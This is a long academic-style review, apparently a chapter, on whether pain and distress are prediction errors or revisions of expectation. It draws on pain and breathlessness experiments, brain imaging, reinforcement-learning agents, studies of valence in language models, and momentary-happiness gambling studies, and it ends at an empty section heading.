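The ratings are compatible with the possibility that mismatch itself added a little pain. Without an announcement, pain ratings for weak heat were 6.3 points higher, while those for strong heat were only 1.6 points lower. This is roughly what would happen if uncertainty pulled both ratings about 4 points towards the middle and every unannounced stimulus hurt about 2.3 points more. In a separate sample of 54 people outside the scanner, unannounced heat hurt more at both intensities, by 2.9 points for weak heat and 0.4 for strong, although the effects of predictability were too small to be sure of. But nobody has shown that the pull is equal in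 both directions, and ratings near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise than to fall. A small effect of mismatch is therefore possible, but the experiment is not evidence for it.

People also rated how painful the heat was, not how much they minded it. *An Integrative Review of the Influence of Expectancies on Pain* (2016) notes some signs that knowing when a pain will come makes it less unpleasant but no less intense, and calls for more research. Experiments on breathlessness have measured unpleasantness and intensity separately. In *The Impact of Unpredictability on Dyspnea Perception, Anxiety and Interoceptive Error Processing*, 32 people rated breathlessness as slightly more unpleasant when it was unpredictable (d = 0.18), but no more intense. *The effect of unpredictability on the perception of breathlessness* (2024) reviews this research and reports greater unpleasantness in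 two studies, one in which the start of each episode was unpredictable and one in which its length was. Most of the studies that measured intensity found that unpredictability had no effect on it.

This is the best evidence from bodily distress for the mismatch view, but it supports only the weak claim that mismatch adds something unpleasant. Breathlessness was still unpleasant when it was predictable. Even the weak claim is uncertain, because a person who can't tell when her breathing will become difficult is also on guard the whole time, and she may dislike that rather than the mismatch.

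The people in Habermann and Büchel's experiment also showed that expecting pain can itself be bad. In the runs where they chose the stimuli, they had to take each intensity five times, in any order. They tended to take the strong heat first and leave the weak heat for the end, presumably to avoid dreading the strong heat. Since they chose every stimulus themselves, strong heat would have surprised them no more late in the run than early. Taking it early makes sense if representing a future pain is unpleasant for as long as one does it.

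### Error signals in the brain

Brain recordings appear more favourable to error theories. Geuter, Boll and colleagues (2017), in *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive coding of pain*, showed 28 people cues that meant a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of painful heat, followed by heat that was either painful or merely warm. The insula is a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Activity in its rear part followed the intensity of the heat. Activity in its front part, along with sweating and the widening of the pupils, fitted a sum of prediction and error better than it fitted intensity. Error counted for about twice as much as prediction in the front of the insula, so one can write the response roughly as

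response = probability of pain + 2 × error

Geuter and colleagues set the error to zero for warm stimuli. For painful heat, the formula gives a response of 0.25 + 2 × 0.75 = 1.75 after a 25% cue and 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.25 after a 75% cue, so the response is larger when pain is less expected. The experiment didn't include fully expected pain, but if the formula extends to it, the response is 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, all of which comes from the prediction.

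The larger response to unexpected pain does not necessarily reflect greater distress, because Geuter and colleagues asked after each stimulus only whether it was painful, not how unpleasant it was. They also looked at a whole-brain activity pattern that usually accompanies reports of heat pain. This pattern depended mainly on the heat's intensity, though a comparison they added afterwards suggested that it was somewhat stronger for unexpected pain (p = .036).

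Horing and Büchel (2022), in *The human insula processes both modality-independent and pain-selective learning signals*, separated the size of a prediction error from its direction by giving 47 people painful heat or loud sounds, each at two intensities. According to a summary in *The Role of the Insula in Chronic Pain and Associated Structural Changes*, the front of the insula responded to the size of the error for both heat and sound, while part of the rear responded to its direction only for pain. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (2023) reports that when a lasting pain became worse or better than people expected, some regions responded only to the worsening and others only to the relief, but the front of the insula responded to both. Its response is therefore a poor candidate for distress, since it occurs with unexpected relief as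 well.

Two studies compared expecting pain with expecting something equally unpleasant but painless, such as disgust. *Sensory-specific predictive models in the human anterior insula* (2019) reports that only the expectation of pain changed the response to pain in the middle and front of the insula. This fits interoceptive inference, in which the brain predicts particular states of the body. If pain and disgust share a general badness, as Carruthers thinks, the brain would have to represent it somewhere else.

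### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

People with *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, report that they feel pain but don't mind it. A patient may smile while saying that a pinprick hurts.

If a doctor pricks such a patient without warning, the patient has not predicted the pain and notices it, but is not distressed. This may be a case of prediction error without distress, which would refute the claim that the two are identical. However, nobody has measured the errors in these patients' brains, and the damage may have removed some of them or reduced their weight. The condition is stronger evidence that the sensory part of pain can occur without the unpleasant part, as evaluativists and imperativists both suppose. That is a difficulty for the view that the sensation of pain is bad in itself.

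Philosophers disagree about what is missing. On one account, the patient has lost the emotional side of pain (*deaffectualization*). On the other, pain occurs, but the patient doesn't feel that it is theirs or that it concerns them (*depersonalization*). Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, tries to reconcile the two accounts. He treats pain as part of the process by which the mind regulates the body over different timescales, and argues that the mind infers a self that both does this regulating and needs it. This model of the self has several levels, and asymbolia and depersonalization arise at different ones.

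Gerrans explains asymbolia within active inference, so it isn't a problem for predictive theories in general. But his explanation makes distress depend on what the brain represents about the self, which a measure of mismatch alone doesn't include.

### A prediction that experience does not revise

Error theories have a good reply to the toothache. The woman's brain makes more than one prediction. She forecasts a pain of 6 for the next hour, and she is right. Her body also has a standing prediction, like the freezing hiker's 37 degrees, that its tissues are intact. That prediction is wrong, so an error persists at a level below the one at which she expects the pain:

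| Prediction | Predicted | Sensed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast for the next hour | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Her body's set point (no damage) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

On this account she hurts because the lower error stays at 6, and she'll go on hurting until a dentist removes its cause. The same explanation works for hunger, and it gives pain a purpose, because an error that learning can't remove requires action.

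Bodily set points can change. Sunburned skin hurts under a normally pleasant shower because injury makes the nerve endings more sensitive. If the set point were an ordinary prediction, repeated damage should lead the body to expect damage, and the error should shrink. Instead, the response grows. An error theorist can say that the injured body gives more weight to signals from the skin. The extra weight makes sense when another injury would be dangerous, but we wouldn't expect it from a prediction that is updated by experience.

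Jepma and colleagues' experiments raise a harder problem for the reply. Every shape preceded the same heat, so the body was equally far from its set point each time, but people felt more pain when they expected more. The lower error alone therefore can't determine how much something hurts. Perhaps the expectation of pain increases the precision, or weight, of the lower error. If the heat produces a lower error of 6, a weight of 1.2 after a high cue would give 7.2, and 0.8 after a low cue would give 4.8. The theory would then fit the results, but the brain's judgement of how much weight to give the signal would explain the whole difference between the two trials.

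In ordinary life, too, pain and signals of damage can each occur without the other. Nerve endings that detect possible injury are often active without causing pain, and people can feel pain in a limb they no longer have. An error theorist can explain pain in a missing limb, since a brain that predicts signals from a foot and receives none has made an error. Signals that cause no pain are harder to explain. The theorist must treat them as errors too small or too imprecise to feel, which may be true but again makes pain depend on an assessment of threat.

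On the set-point reply, the toothache is an error because the woman's jaw departs from the undamaged state her body is set to maintain, whatever she thinks will happen. Other defences of the mismatch view treated the cold shower and the prisoner in the dark cell the same way. This may rescue the view, but "error" could also have become another name for an unmet preference, in the loose sense that her body "wants" an undamaged jaw and doesn't have one.

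The bodily version is better than those defences in one respect, because physiologists can measure many set points independently of how anyone feels. They can find out which temperature a body defends before they ask whether someone feels cold. So the theory's defenders can't explain every case of distress by inventing a suitable expectation afterwards. This check works for cold, thirst and injury, but not for distress at being turned down for a job, because physiologists have found no set point for that.

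If the error is defined as a gap between the body's condition and the condition it needs to be in, the mismatch view is very close to evaluativism, the view that unpleasantness represents what is bad for the organism. The two views then differ only on whether distress is the gap itself or the representation of it. Heat can hurt more because someone expected it to hurt, which supports the view that distress is the representation.

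### Relief after failure

A student auditions for a conservatoire, as her parents have always wanted, and fails. She expected to pass and had worked towards it for years, so the result is far from both her forecast and her stated goal, but she feels relieved.

Jiang's *On Valence* (2025) argues that a simple discrepancy between outcome and goal can't explain cases like this, or the opposite case of people who reach a goal and feel distress. Jiang proposes three stages. The brain first forms a rough representation of what is happening, and anything urgent can set off a fast bodily response. It then corrects its errors until it settles on an interpretation. By then it "knows" what has happened, but the knowledge is neither good nor bad. Valence comes in the third stage, when the brain evaluates the interpretation in relation to the self's goals, values and memories. On this account, the feeling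 can't be the error, because it arrives after the brain has minimised the error.

The student's relief is less of a problem for the update view. She may have been dreading four years of practice rooms, in which case she now expects a better future than she did that morning. Jiang's argument works much better against theories that compare an outcome with one fixed goal than against theories that include everything a person expects and wants.

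Relief seems to depend on what people take a situation to mean. Researchers have shown people a stimulus at the moment an electric shock ends. When the shocks came without warning, the stimulus calmed people's startle reflex, as a reward would, but they rated it as unpleasant. *Pain predictability reverses valence ratings of a relief-associated stimulus* (2013) hypothesized that people would rate the stimulus as pleasant if they could predict the shocks, because they would no longer connect it with the pain, and the ratings did reverse. The pain stopped in both cases, so its ending alone doesn't determine the rating.

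Jiang and Luo give the third stage a formula, and prediction error returns in it:

valence = α × self-prediction error × self-representation + β × remembered valence

The self-prediction error is the distance between the self a situation brings to mind and the self the person expected to be in it. The remembered valence comes from the past episode that the situation most resembles, and α and β are weights. Jiang and Luo suggest that a close match may feel like confidence or pride and a mismatch like guilt or shame. The student expected to be someone who passes auditions, so the self-prediction error points towards shame. Her relief has to come from the remembered valence, perhaps from a memory of giving up something else she had never enjoyed. But that memory already has a valence, and the formula doesn't explain how the earliest such memory got one.

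Pain also doesn't seem to require a judgement about the self. A newborn cries when a nurse pricks her heel, though she has no life story for the pain to conflict with. Jiang's first stage allows for "primitive affective states" such as alarm, which arise quickly and without interpretation. If these states feel bad, distress doesn't always need the third stage. Otherwise, Jiang's account implies that the newborn isn't in distress, which few people who have held a crying baby would accept.

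## Separating error from revision in a learning agent

In people, a prediction error, a worse outlook and a lasting revision of expectations usually occur together, and nobody can switch one off to see whether the bad feeling stops too. In an artificial agent, a programmer can switch one off by changing one number. The agents discussed here use *reinforcement learning*, a kind of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards (which can be negative) and learns to act in ways that bring more reward.

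The agent keeps a *value*, V(s), for each state s it can be in. This is the total reward it expects from then on. Starkweather and Uchida write it as

V = reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the agent receives a reward r and moves from state s to state s′, it computes the *temporal-difference error*, a form of reward prediction error,

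δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and then changes V(s) by αδ, where α is the learning rate. Setting α to zero leaves the error δ in place and removes the stored revision αδ.

### A locked door and some missing dust

Hyvärinen (2024), in *Painful intelligence*, uses the theory of AI to explain human suffering. One of his examples, from the chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, is a cleaning robot on its way to a dusty room that finds the door locked. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each gram of dust and γ is 1. In the corridor it expects 10 grams, all of them in the room. With the door locked, it can expect only 4 grams from other rooms. It wasn't due to collect anything yet, so

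δ = 0 + 4 − 10 = −6

Now suppose the robot is in a bedroom, where it expects to collect 6 grams under the bed and then another 4 on the landing. It finds nothing under the bed and still expects 4 on the landing, so again δ = 0 + 4 − 10 = −6. But its expectation for the landing hasn't changed, so the whole error comes from the 6 grams missing under the bed.

The robot's outlook did not worsen in the bedroom, even though V fell from 10 to 4. V would also have fallen to 4 if the dust had been there, because the robot would have collected 6 grams and expected 4 more. Measuring a change of outlook therefore requires comparing what the agent now expects from the future with what it had expected to remain at this point, not with the total it expected a moment ago.

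The error can also be zero while the outlook worsens. If the robot finds 6 unexpected grams in the corridor just as it discovers the locked door, δ = 6 + 4 − 10 = 0.

| | Reward now, against expectation | Change of outlook | Error δ | Stored revision, α = 0.1 | Stored revision, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 0 | −6 | −6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Missing dust | −6 | 0 | −6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Locked door, dust in corridor | +6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

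If distress is a negative δ, the locked door and the missing dust are equally bad. If distress is a change of outlook, only the locked door is bad, whether or not there was dust in the corridor. If distress is the stored revision, the locked door and the missing dust are equally bad for a robot that learns, and neither is bad for a robot that doesn't.

The missing dust is difficult for the update view to explain, because people mind losing something they were about to enjoy, even if nothing later depends on it. A defender can reply that the split between present and future depends on how finely one divides time. A diner who sees a burnt steak coming out of the kitchen lowers her expectations for the next ten minutes, so by the time she tastes it, she expects little enjoyment from it. The split is exact for the robot because it moves in fixed steps, but a person may nearly always learn of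 a loss slightly before experiencing it.

The dust in the corridor is harder to explain on a version of the view that counts only the future. A child who was promised an ice cream tomorrow but gets it today has one less treat to look forward to, yet she isn't upset. A defender could say that today's pleasure outweighs a real pang about tomorrow, but this relies on a hidden discomfort, as the mismatch view did for lottery wins. It is simpler to suppose that present and future count together, as they do in δ.

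### Happiness as an error

In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) propose defining an agent's happiness as the temporal-difference error δ, with a negative δ as unhappiness. They set aside whether the agent experiences anything. They also distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they identify with the reward itself.

They don't use reward as the measure because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, but it would make an agent whose happiness was its reward 5 happier at every step. The addition cancels out of δ once the agent has learned the new values. If γ is 0.9, an extra 5 at each step raises every value by 50, so δ changes by 5 + 0.9 × 50 − 50 = 0.

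Daswani and Leike divide δ into *payout*, the reward compared with the expected reward, and *good news*, the change in what the agent expects from the future. These are the second and third columns of the table. In one example, Mary is on a budget flight and an attendant gives her a free drink. As she starts drinking it, she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is slightly positive and the news is terrible, so she is unhappy. In another example, Alice has joined a trial of a drug that gives more pleasure with each morning's dose but does lasting harm, and she doesn't know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo. The pleasure is evidence that she is getting the drug, so she grows unhappy while her rewards rise.

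They also consider a version of Mary who was afraid of flying and expected a crash. The engine failure hardly changes her expectations, so by the definition she is happy about the drink, which is hard to believe of anyone on a falling plane. The update view has the same consequence, and both views leave out the fear she has felt since take-off.

δ can be negative even when the agent's expectation is correct. Suppose the robot knows that the door is locked on half of all days, and that a day is worth 16 with the door open and 4 with it locked. Its expectation of 10 is correct, but on a locked day δ is still −6. Daswani and Leike call this source of happiness or unhappiness *luck*, and separate it from *pessimism*, which is expecting less than the world offers. They prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, because good and bad luck balance. Such an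 agent also has nothing more to learn, so a sensible programmer would reduce α towards zero. If distress were the stored revision, a gambler who knew the odds exactly would never mind losing.

An agent can even be unhappy on average without anything to revise. Some agents learn the value of the best possible behavior while their programmer makes them act differently, for instance by sometimes choosing at random. Daswani and Leike prove that once such an agent has learned those values, its expected happiness can't be above zero. Suppose the robot has learned that its best route is worth 10 and that a certain corridor is worth 4, and the program sends it down the corridor. Their formula gives a happiness of 4 − 10 = −6. But the error the robot learns from compares the outcome with the value of the action it took, so that error is 4 − 4 = 0 and the robot has nothing to revise.

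### Frustration and its baseline

Hyvärinen assumes that suffering is mainly frustration, and that frustration is an error signal used for learning. In *Frustration due to reward prediction error* he first defines frustration as *reward loss*, the expected reward minus the obtained reward, or zero if the agent got more than it expected. This covers the missing dust but not the locked door, where no reward was due. He therefore moves to the reward prediction error, which covers both. The locked door is like hearing well in advance that an event you were looking forward to has been cancelled. You suffer at once, although the enjoyment wasn't due until the event.

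Hyvärinen's account is therefore close to the update view, if that view is read as a claim about outlook. He calls the signal an error, but in his examples the suffering comes from news that makes the expected future worse. The two accounts differ only when a reward due at that moment fails to arrive.

He also asks why a low value shouldn't count as suffering by itself. A robot in a building with almost no dust can expect very little, which seems bad even without any error. He answers that a value is low only relative to a baseline, which expectation supplies. That baseline changes with experience, so a robot that has spent a while in an unusually dusty building comes to expect that much dust. It then stops getting positive error and is frustrated when it returns to an ordinary building.

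A moving baseline makes sense for dust, but much less for injury. A robot that has learned to expect a loss of 6 at every step has a δ of zero, like the woman with the toothache. Daswani and Leike could say that it has displeasure without unhappiness, since they treat reward separately. This puts the badness of the pain in r, as Carruthers's account does.

### An agent that cannot learn

With α at zero, the robot's values never change. It still computes δ, and its outlook still falls from 10 to 4 when it moves from the corridor to the locked door, because both values of V are already in its memory. The next day it starts down the corridor with a value of 10 again, and the same thing happens.

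Daswani and Leike notice the same effect with happiness. In one of their examples, an agent reaches a state that gives a reward of 2 at every step, where it had expected almost none. Its happiness fades to zero if it learns, but otherwise stays about the same forever.

The same arithmetic applies to punishment. Suppose the agent loses 2 at every step in a state that it values at 0, with γ = 0.5. Without learning, δ stays at −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls to −0.2 after one step and the next error is −1.9. After 14 revisions the error is below 1 in magnitude, and it keeps shrinking as the value approaches −4. Turning off learning in this state therefore keeps distress from shrinking if distress is a negative δ, but prevents it entirely if distress is the stored revision.

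Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, takes a position close to the second of these. He holds that valence is identical to *goal-relative prediction error*, an evaluation of whether an outcome moved the system towards or away from its goals. Surprise alone doesn't determine valence, since a lottery win is surprising but pleasant. The evaluation must also serve to change later behaviour. A thermostat compares the temperature with its setting but never changes how it responds, so on his account it feels nothing. By default, the same applies to any system with a fixed policy.

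Berg starts from the fact that a learner needs more than the size of its error. An error of 0.3 doesn't indicate which way a network should change its internal settings, so learning needs a signed quantity. He then argues that signed evaluation and felt valence have the same structure and function, so the best explanation is that they are the same thing, just as heat is the motion of molecules.

The first step doesn't establish the sign that the second step depends on. Suppose a network predicts tomorrow's temperature, and the answer is 20 degrees. Guesses of 15 and 25 produce errors with opposite signs, because the network should raise one and lower the other, but both are equally far off. The sign here indicates which way to adjust the guess, not whether things went well. In reinforcement learning, the sign of δ does mean better or worse, but Berg's argument is meant to cover both kinds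 of learning.

He also says that a system can feel bad without being at all surprised, for instance when it expects a large penalty and receives it. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit his formula for evaluation, the temporal-difference error, which is zero for a fully expected loss. For the expected penalty to feel bad, the evaluation has to compare the outcome with the goal rather than with the expectation, as in the set-point reply to the toothache.

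Making the feeling depend on learning also has a strange consequence. Suppose two robots reach the same locked door and compute the same prediction error, a δ of −6. One then changes its stored value, and the other doesn't because its learning rate, α, is zero. On Berg's account only the first felt anything, although the two were doing exactly the same thing until then. He could answer that the feeling depends on being connected to a learning mechanism, not on the later change. That leaves open whether a robot with an α of one in a billion feels anything, since it is connected but will never noticeably learn. Berg allows for degrees of consciousness, but he ties them to how rich the evaluation is, and this robot's evaluation is as rich as that of its fast-learning twin.

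The other views have different implications for the frozen agent. On the simple rate view, it is neutral after the first step, because its error in the punishing state is constant. On the version with expected progress, it would be disappointed forever if its programmer also gave it a fixed expectation that errors will shrink, since it can't learn to drop that expectation. Its affective charge can also turn negative, because its beliefs about plans can shift without any stored change. On the represented-value view, learning is irrelevant, and a frozen agent could be distressed if it represented its own condition as bad in the right way, which a table of numbers for corridors probably doesn't do.

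### Revising expectations by thinking

An agent can revise its expectations without any new observation. In the chapter *Thoughts wandering by default*, Hyvärinen uses two techniques from AI to explain why the mind drifts to past embarrassments and future interviews. In *experience replay*, an agent stores what happened at each step (the state before, the action, the reward and the state after) and later reruns its learning rule on these records, because one pass changes the values too little. In *planning*, it simulates actions that it hasn't taken.

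Suppose the robot replays the locked door overnight in its charging station. With α = 0.1, the real event lowered the corridor's value from 10 to 9.4. The first replay gives an error of 4 − 9.4 = −5.4 and lowers the value to 8.86, and the second gives an error of −4.86. The robot revises the value without observing anything new, but each revision still depends on an error, which the learning rule computes by comparing the stored value with the stored outcome.

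If the replays continue until the value settles at 4, the stored revisions total −6 and the errors total −60. A slower learner, with α = 0.01, has the same total revision but a total error of −600. If each error hurts, then going over a bad event many times and learning a little each time is much worse than learning the lesson at once.

This fits what Hyvärinen says about people. A mistake might cause only a moment's frustration if we never thought of it again, but replaying it produces regret many times over, and he suggests that most human suffering may come from remembered and anticipated events. But he thinks learning from a simulation doesn't have to feel bad. The brain must activate its estimates of value to plan, but in principle it could do so without unpleasantness. He suggests that evolution produced a shortcut, in which simulated events pass through the same networks as real ones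 and trigger the same suffering signal. If that is right, the error and the feeling are separate but happen to be linked in us, and an agent without that link could replay its failures without feeling bad. It is at least possible that the sleeping rats in which neuroscientists first observed replay were learning from bad experiences without suffering again.

Planning offers a cleaner case. Suppose the robot has stored the fact that the caretaker locks the room at six, and its clock shows half past six, but it hasn't yet combined these facts. When it does, its expectation falls from 10 to 4, although it has sensed nothing new. In the same way, a woman lying in a bath just as warm as she predicted may be horrified to realise that the holiday she has booked clashes with her sister's wedding.

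The update view explains the woman's case more easily than the mismatch view does, as with the person who lies awake talking herself into a worse outlook. Defenders of the mismatch view can say that her belief about the wedding conflicts with her belief about the holiday, so the error lies between two beliefs. But that extends the definition of error to any change of mind, and a large change of mind about a neutral matter, such as which of two kings reigned first, isn't horrifying.

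Daswani and Leike's formula also doesn't capture the moment when the robot works out that the door is locked, because it applies one set of estimates to both ends of a step. While the robot waits in the corridor with its old estimates, δ = 0 + 10 − 10 = 0, and once it has worked out that the door is locked, δ = 0 + 4 − 4 = 0. The fall from 10 to 4 happens between the two calculations. Subtracting the old estimate from the new one would fix this by giving −6, but happiness would then respond directly to revisions of the agent's estimates.

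The repaired formula shouldn't respond to every revision, though. When the robot lowers the corridor's stored value while sitting in its charging station, it changes what it will expect the next time it is in the corridor. Its present outlook stays the same unless that change also lowers the station's value. Similarly, a person can learn that a restaurant she never meant to visit is worse than she thought, and not mind.

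### Looking for valence in artificial systems

A robot with a δ of −6 need not feel anything, and researchers disagree about what else it would need in order to feel something. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, collects 13 conditions that others have proposed, several of which concern learning. According to one, conscious pain must act as a signal that trains the higher levels of a learning system, so a robot whose learning is frozen would not meet the condition. According to another, pain is a state in an agent's model of itself that represents the gap between its present state and its goal, and a robot could keep such a model after its learning had stopped. The entry on predictive processing includes both the rate view and Affective Inference Theory, which disagree with each other.

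Campero cautions that the list of 13 isn't exhaustive and that its entries differ in kind. Some are proposed as necessary conditions for valenced experience, some as sufficient conditions, and some only as one way of producing it. One therefore can't score a system by counting how many it meets.

Recent work on language models raises the further question of whether the error belongs to the agent at all. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines three studies that claim to find *functional valence* in these models, meaning states that play the causal role of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whether or not they are conscious. In one, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to navigate a maze described in text, where some squares carried rewards and others penalties. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked success and failure,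 both in the maze and on unrelated maths problems.

Williams separates passing states from stored ones. The pain of a stubbed toe begins, peaks and fades, while the belief that stubbing a toe hurts can last for years, and only the pain is valence. This counts against treating a stored revision as a feeling, but a passing state could still be the signal that causes the revision. Williams finds no evidence that the direction in the maze study causes revisions in this way. During training, the reward came from outside the model and changed its parameters directly, so the model didn't need to represent the reward to learn.

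If so, the error existed in the training program and perhaps nowhere in the model. Daswani and Leike require an agent's happiness to depend only on information the agent has, and by that standard such an error isn't the model's unhappiness. The same objection applies to Berg's suggestion that training a large network amounts to an extended and mostly negative experience because each step starts from what the network got wrong. A programmer could also subtract 10 from every error score, which would make most of the scores negative without changing any step of learning. Whether training counts as mostly bad shouldn't depend on such a change. The objection that the error lies outside the model is weaker against Berg's other suggestion. Language models adapt to what they read in a conversation even when their settings no longer change, and if they do so by evaluating their own progress, the evaluation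 takes place inside the model.

Even an internal state that tracks how things are going may not be valence. Williams points out that a cool-headed chess player can follow her declining chances without much displeasure. The state could also be a preference, a judgement about value, or part of playing a character. *The Pain Axis* (2026) cautions that a direction researchers extract by contrasting two sets of texts may capture something merely correlated with the concept they wanted.

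A state's effect on what a system does is better evidence. Ren and colleagues gave language models a way to end a conversation, and the models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they reported as making them less happy, though the strength of this tendency varied a good deal between models. Williams notes that the models may just have learned which topics are inappropriate, and proposes changing the internal state directly while keeping the conversation the same, to see whether the model then leaves.

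## Experiments on whether feelings follow error or learning

Experimenters can give people a game in which there is nothing to learn, even though they can't set a person's learning rate to zero. If losing still makes the players unhappy, unhappiness doesn't require a stored revision of expectations.

### Gambling at even odds

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) used a game of this kind in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. While in a brain scanner, 26 volunteers each made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. A volunteer might choose between getting nothing and taking a gamble in which she would win 65 pence or lose 36. If she gambled, she waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three choices, she moved a cursor along a line to report how happy she was at that moment.

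Their model of these ratings adds up the effects of recent events:

happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the certain amount, if she took it. If she gambled, EV is the average of the two possible results, and RPE is the actual result minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure the strength of the three effects, and w₀ is her baseline. The forgetting factor γ makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won just now.

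All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on the error was larger than the weight on the expected value. Suppose the weight on the error is 6 points of happiness per pound and the weight on the expected value is 3. A gamble for £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1, so winning raises happiness by 3 + 6 = 9 points and getting nothing lowers it by 3 (3 − 6 = −3). If the gamble is between nothing and losing £2, the expected value is −£1, so getting nothing raises happiness by −3 + 6 = 3 points.

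The equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical volunteer's ratings. Total winnings mattered much less. The volunteers started with £20 and finished with about £28.50, but they weren't reliably happier at the end.

Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the game in a phone app. There, 18,420 unpaid people made 30 choices for points and rated their happiness 12 times. All three weights were positive in each of the 92 groups into which the researchers divided the players, and also when they used only each player's first rating after making some choices. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a preregistered repeat of the experiment by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021), which mostly confirmed the results.

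The experiment is evidence about stored revision only if players knew the odds. Blain and Rutledge later described the probabilities in this task as explicit, and in *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder*, which copied the design, players were correctly told that they had a 50% chance of winning. A player who knows this has no reason to expect less from the next gamble after losing one. Rutledge and colleagues note that the errors in their task "do not modify behavior". A few players may have believed in lucky streaks and revised their expectations anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain a result found in thousands of people. The best conclusion is that mood can fall even when the person has nothing useful to learn from the outcome.

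This is evidence against the update view if the view concerns stored revisions, but not if it concerns a person's outlook. A volunteer who has £5 and takes a gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing can expect to end up with £6. If she gets nothing, her error is −£1, and the amount she expects to take home also falls by £1. Because she can't spend the money in the scanner, one could even say that every result is information about what she will have later. But the phone players' points were never worth anything, so a defender of the update view has to assume that they wanted a high score for its own sake.

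Winning and losing an even gamble are equally surprising but have opposite effects on happiness, as with the two emails about the job. This is further evidence against the strong version of the mismatch view.

### Feelings before the result

In another version of the experiment, Rutledge and colleagues hid about half of the gambles' results from 21 volunteers. The screen showed only that the computer had added the outcome to the volunteer's total. Choosing a gamble with a good average payoff made people happier even if they never learned what it paid. This suggests that a good prospect feels good by itself, although someone who thinks feelings follow prediction error can reply that the offer was better than the volunteer had expected.

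The model therefore allows for dread as well as disappointment. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline could make a one-hour delay feel good on balance by first announcing a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. If the other possibility is no delay, and an hour counts like a lost pound, the average expected outcome is −3, which lowers the passenger's happiness by 9 points. The one-hour delay is then 2 hours better than expected and adds 12 points, for a total of +3. But until she learns how long the delay will be, only the −9 applies.

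The brain data did not establish what produces the feeling. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that receives dopamine signals, followed the same quantities as the happiness model and correlated with later happiness ratings. But the researchers did not find that this activity accounted for the link between events and happiness. They suggest it might do so only in games where errors change behaviour.

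### Betting on two cars

In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) designed a game in which people did have something to learn. Each of the 75 players bet on one of two cars in every race. In the stable condition, one car had an 80% chance of winning for all 80 races. In the volatile condition, the better car changed every 20 races. Players knew which condition they were in but had to work out which car was better. Before each bet, they saw how many points each car would earn them if it won. These amounts varied at random, independently of the cars' chances of winning.

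This design separates two errors. The *probability prediction error* is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus the player's estimate of her car's chance of winning. The *reward prediction error* is the number of points she receives minus the number she expected on average. If she gives her car an even chance and it wins, her probability error is 0.5 whether the win earns 10 points or 80, but her reward error is 5 in the first case and 40 in the second. Only the probability error is useful for learning which car is faster.

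Happiness followed the probability error more closely than the reward error. In the stable condition, a model using the probability error explained 50% of the variation in ratings, compared with 38% for a model using the reward error. In the volatile condition, the figures were 44% and 39%. Adding the player's estimate of her chance of winning to the probability-error model raised its figure to 58% in the stable condition and 62% in the volatile condition.

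Blain and Rutledge's data count against the idea that people feel better or worse depending on how much they learn, although the paper's title could suggest it. From people's bets, they estimated an average learning rate of 0.16 in the stable condition and 0.47 in the volatile one. A player who gives her car an 80% chance of winning and sees it lose would lower her estimate by about 0.13 in the stable condition and 0.38 in the volatile one. If revising the estimate were the unpleasant part, the loss should feel about three times as bad in the volatile condition. But the probability error had slightly less effect on happiness there, with a weight of 1.14 compared with 1.32. People with higher learning rates also didn't react more strongly to errors.

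These results are the most direct evidence that a bad feeling isn't a stored revision of expectations. They aren't conclusive, because the learning rates are estimates and 75 people are too few to rule out a weak relationship between learning and feeling. But a threefold difference in learning should have been easy to see in the ratings, which varied by about the same amount in both conditions.

### Errors or simply wins?

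One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the best model just amounted to a count of wins. The model has one term for the player's estimate and another for the outcome minus that estimate. If the two terms have equal weights, the estimate cancels out and only the outcome remains. In their published replies, Blain and Rutledge describe testing a model that used only the history of wins and losses. The model with expectations was better supported in the stable condition, but neither was clearly better in the volatile condition, so the ratings there don't show whether players minded being wrong about the car or just minded losing.

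Losses lowered happiness more than wins raised it. A small hidden discomfort in every error would produce this asymmetry, but so could a difference in the size of the errors. Players won 81% of their bets in the stable condition and 63% in the volatile one, so losses were usually larger errors than wins. For example, if a player expects an 80% chance of winning, a win is an error of 0.2 and a loss an error of −0.8. The asymmetry was also smaller in the volatile condition, as expected if error size explains it.

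The reply to the reviewers also includes a result relevant to the rate view. If people respond to whether things are improving or deteriorating faster and faster, two losses in a row might feel worse than the same two losses apart. Blain and Rutledge added a term for consecutive errors in the same direction and found no reliable effect. This is a crude test of the rate view, but the result doesn't support it.

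### Why prize size mattered in only one game

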